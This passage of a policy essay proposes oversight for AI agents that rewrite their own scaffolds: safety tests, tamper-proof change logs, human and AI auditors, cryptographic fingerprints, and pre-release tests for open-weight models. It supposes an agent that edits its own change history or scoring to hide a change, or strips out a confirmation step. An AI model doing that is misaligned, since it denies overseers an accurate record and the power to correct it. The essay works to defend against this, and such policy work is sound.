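An agent can lose a safeguard without gaining any ability, so the nightly measurement should also include some safety tests, such as measuring the share of harmful requests the agent refuses. The last approved version should be the baseline for these tests too. Testing every month, whatever the nightly scores, would catch some of the changes the nightly measurement misses and limit how long they can last unnoticed.

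### Records, scoring and approval

These rules can work only if the developer knows which scaffold was running when. A versioned record would save each change with its date, its author (a person or an agent), the reason for it and any test results. Programmers already keep most of this for ordinary software. The tamper-proof logs described in the Economic Observer column would provide such a record, and Khanna's bill would make it a crime for employees to disable logging. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want audits to track scaffold changes, which would also require a record, though they don't specify its contents.

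The agent must not be able to alter the record of its changes or the way they are scored, since an agent that can edit its own history can hide a change. The gate that stops one system from running every stage of the loop would move evaluation outside that system, as several research systems already do. Of all the designs, this one probably gives the most benefit for the resources it needs. It needs few, doesn't slow the agent down, and protects the measurements that the other rules depend on.

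Human approval is more expensive. If a company's agents make 10,000 lasting changes a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the reviewing takes

10,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 833 hours

a day, or the full working day of about 104 people. Reviewers with that workload would soon approve changes without reading them. If only 1 percent of the changes needed approval, one person could do it in a little over eight hours.

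An AI auditor could help, but its false alarms would create another backlog. The best auditor in the tampering study wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of harmless edits, which would mean about 930 false alarms a day.

The company therefore has to decide in advance which changes need approval. Khanna's list of objectives, containment and shutdown controls is a better starting point than the size of a change, because a one-line edit can remove a confirmation step. The company could reasonably add permissions, logging, scoring and the improver's code to the list. An agent could then save notes and fix its tools without approval, as long as the software kept those files separate from the protected ones. In scaffolds where one program does everything, engineers would first have to split it up.

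This would still miss the harmless-looking notes and workflows that made agents less safe in experiments. Periodic safety tests of the whole agent are the backup for those.

### Systems that never leave the laboratory

Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would miss the most important case, which is agents doing research inside the company. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites OpenAI's report that, as of September 2026, its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. These agents can change a company's pace of research long before a customer sees the result.

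The federal bills would cover these systems. According to Reason, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies to deployment "either internally or externally", and its sponsors want the new agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle. Under Khanna's plan, independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the regulator.

Permanent auditors would also help with commercial secrecy, which matters more for scaffolds than for weights. A rival would need expensive hardware to run a stolen model, but the idea behind a good scaffold may fit on a page. Anthropic has withheld evidence about its research pace because publishing it might help competitors, so companies would surely resist sending regulators a full history of their best scaffolds.

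A developer may not need to publish its scaffold to have its record of changes checked. It could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the scaffold. An auditor inside the company could later read the saved versions and check them against the fingerprints to see whether anyone had rewritten the history. The public would still have to trust the auditor's conclusions, as it already does with much financial and nuclear inspection.

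### Models that anyone can download

None of these designs works well once people can download the weights. A private user has no safety framework, keeps no records for a regulator and uses far less than one-third of the original training compute. The EU's rules would not apply to this user, and California's apply only to developers of frontier models.

The proposed ban on possession would legally cover private users, but enforcing it against them would be nearly impossible. An agent that rewrites its prompts on someone's own computer looks like any other program from outside. Inspectors would have to search private machines for software that millions of people may be using harmlessly. Enforcement is even harder because users can download models released in countries with different rules. Sanders, Casar and Khanna all want the United States to seek agreements with other governments, but no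 such agreement on self-improving AI exists yet.

The best point for a rule is therefore the developer's decision to release the weights. Before release, the developer could let the model improve its own scaffold on a fixed budget and run the safety tests on the result. $10,000 would be more than the 15 rounds of SICA cost (about $7,000) and very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If the improved agent came close to a threshold, the developer could keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access.

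The result of a release test for an open-weight model would go out of date once a stronger model could write a better scaffold for it. The developer could repeat the test with scaffolds written by each new model and publish a warning if the result changed, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The test therefore needs a wider safety margin than one for a model the developer can still withdraw.
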